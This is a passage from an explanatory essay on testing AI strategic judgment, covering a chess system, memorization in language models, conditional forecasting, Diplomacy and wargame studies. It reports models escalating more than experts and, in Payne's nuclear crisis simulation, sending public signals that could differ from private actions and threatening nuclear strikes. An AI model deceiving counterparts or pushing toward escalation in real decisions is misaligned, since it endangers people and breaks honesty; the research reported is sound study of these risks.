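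A chess system that writes fluent explanations may owe its strength to something other than language. Researchers at Princeton released Queen in October 2026. It combines a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero with a small language model that learned to put what the network computes into words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for the engine network. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The 290-point gap between Queen and the network implies an expected score of 16% for Queen in games between them.

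A rating also doesn't show how much of a model's play is memory. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) proposes measuring this by sorting positions into three groups. Books, forums and databases cover some positions so thoroughly that a model can recall good moves. Others are similar enough to those well-known positions for a model to adapt what it remembers. In the third group, neither recall nor adaptation helps much, so a model has to work the position out. One reason for caution is that the network Mészáros and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish matched the engine much less often when the starting position was unfamiliar.

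A similar distinction would help in testing strategists. A model that recommends a blockade in a crisis closely modelled on Cuba may just be repeating Kennedy's decision from 1962. A crisis with no close precedent would be a harder test, but its designers would have more trouble judging the answers.

### Can a good forecaster choose a strategy?

Strategy requires conditional forecasts, which estimate how each possible action would change the chances of an outcome. The main tests mostly leave these out. Kennedy, for example, needed to know how a blockade, an air strike or a trade would change the chances that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge for AI. They are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. A system could therefore match superforecasters on every resolved question and still give bad advice about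 what to do.

The rules of a game determine who wins, so Cicero's rank in the top 10% of Diplomacy players measures how well it made decisions against people, though those decisions did not come from imitation alone. Success in Diplomacy may not carry over to real negotiations, which have no fixed rules and no agreed way of scoring.

Wargames are closer to real crises but usually have no correct answers to score against. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their choices. They also failed to account properly for differences between opponents. In the other, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended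 to escalate simplified conflicts.

If the models were more aggressive than the experts, they imitated the experts poorly, but their decisions weren't necessarily worse. In 1914, for example, advisers who resembled the experts of the day would have recommended attack. The models' sensitivity to wording is better evidence of bad judgment, because two descriptions of the same situation should lead to the same decision.

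### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's own study, published in February 2026, is much larger. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games in which each side led a nuclear-armed power loosely based on one of the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as in the recorded discussions among Kennedy's advisers.

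On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

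Each model played 12 games against the others. Claude won eight, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. This is a small sample, and a model with an even chance in every game would win at least eight of 12 about 19% of the time. Whether Claude or GPT-5.2 did better also depended on the scenario. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

News coverage focused on nuclear weapons, but accounts differ on what happened in 95% of the simulated crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says the models threatened nuclear strikes, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) says a model used nuclear weapons. The difference matters because leaders often make nuclear threats in the hope of avoiding a war. Payne describes full strategic nuclear attacks as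 rare, but he also found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

The win rates measure success against other models under one set of rules. No people played, so the study can't show whether the models would do better or worse than human leaders. The rules may have encouraged aggression. Every game between the models had a winner, and 86% ended with one side knocked out.

No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave something up to end the Cuban missile crisis, and historians can count that as a success for both. A simulation that always ends with one winner cannot record such a result.
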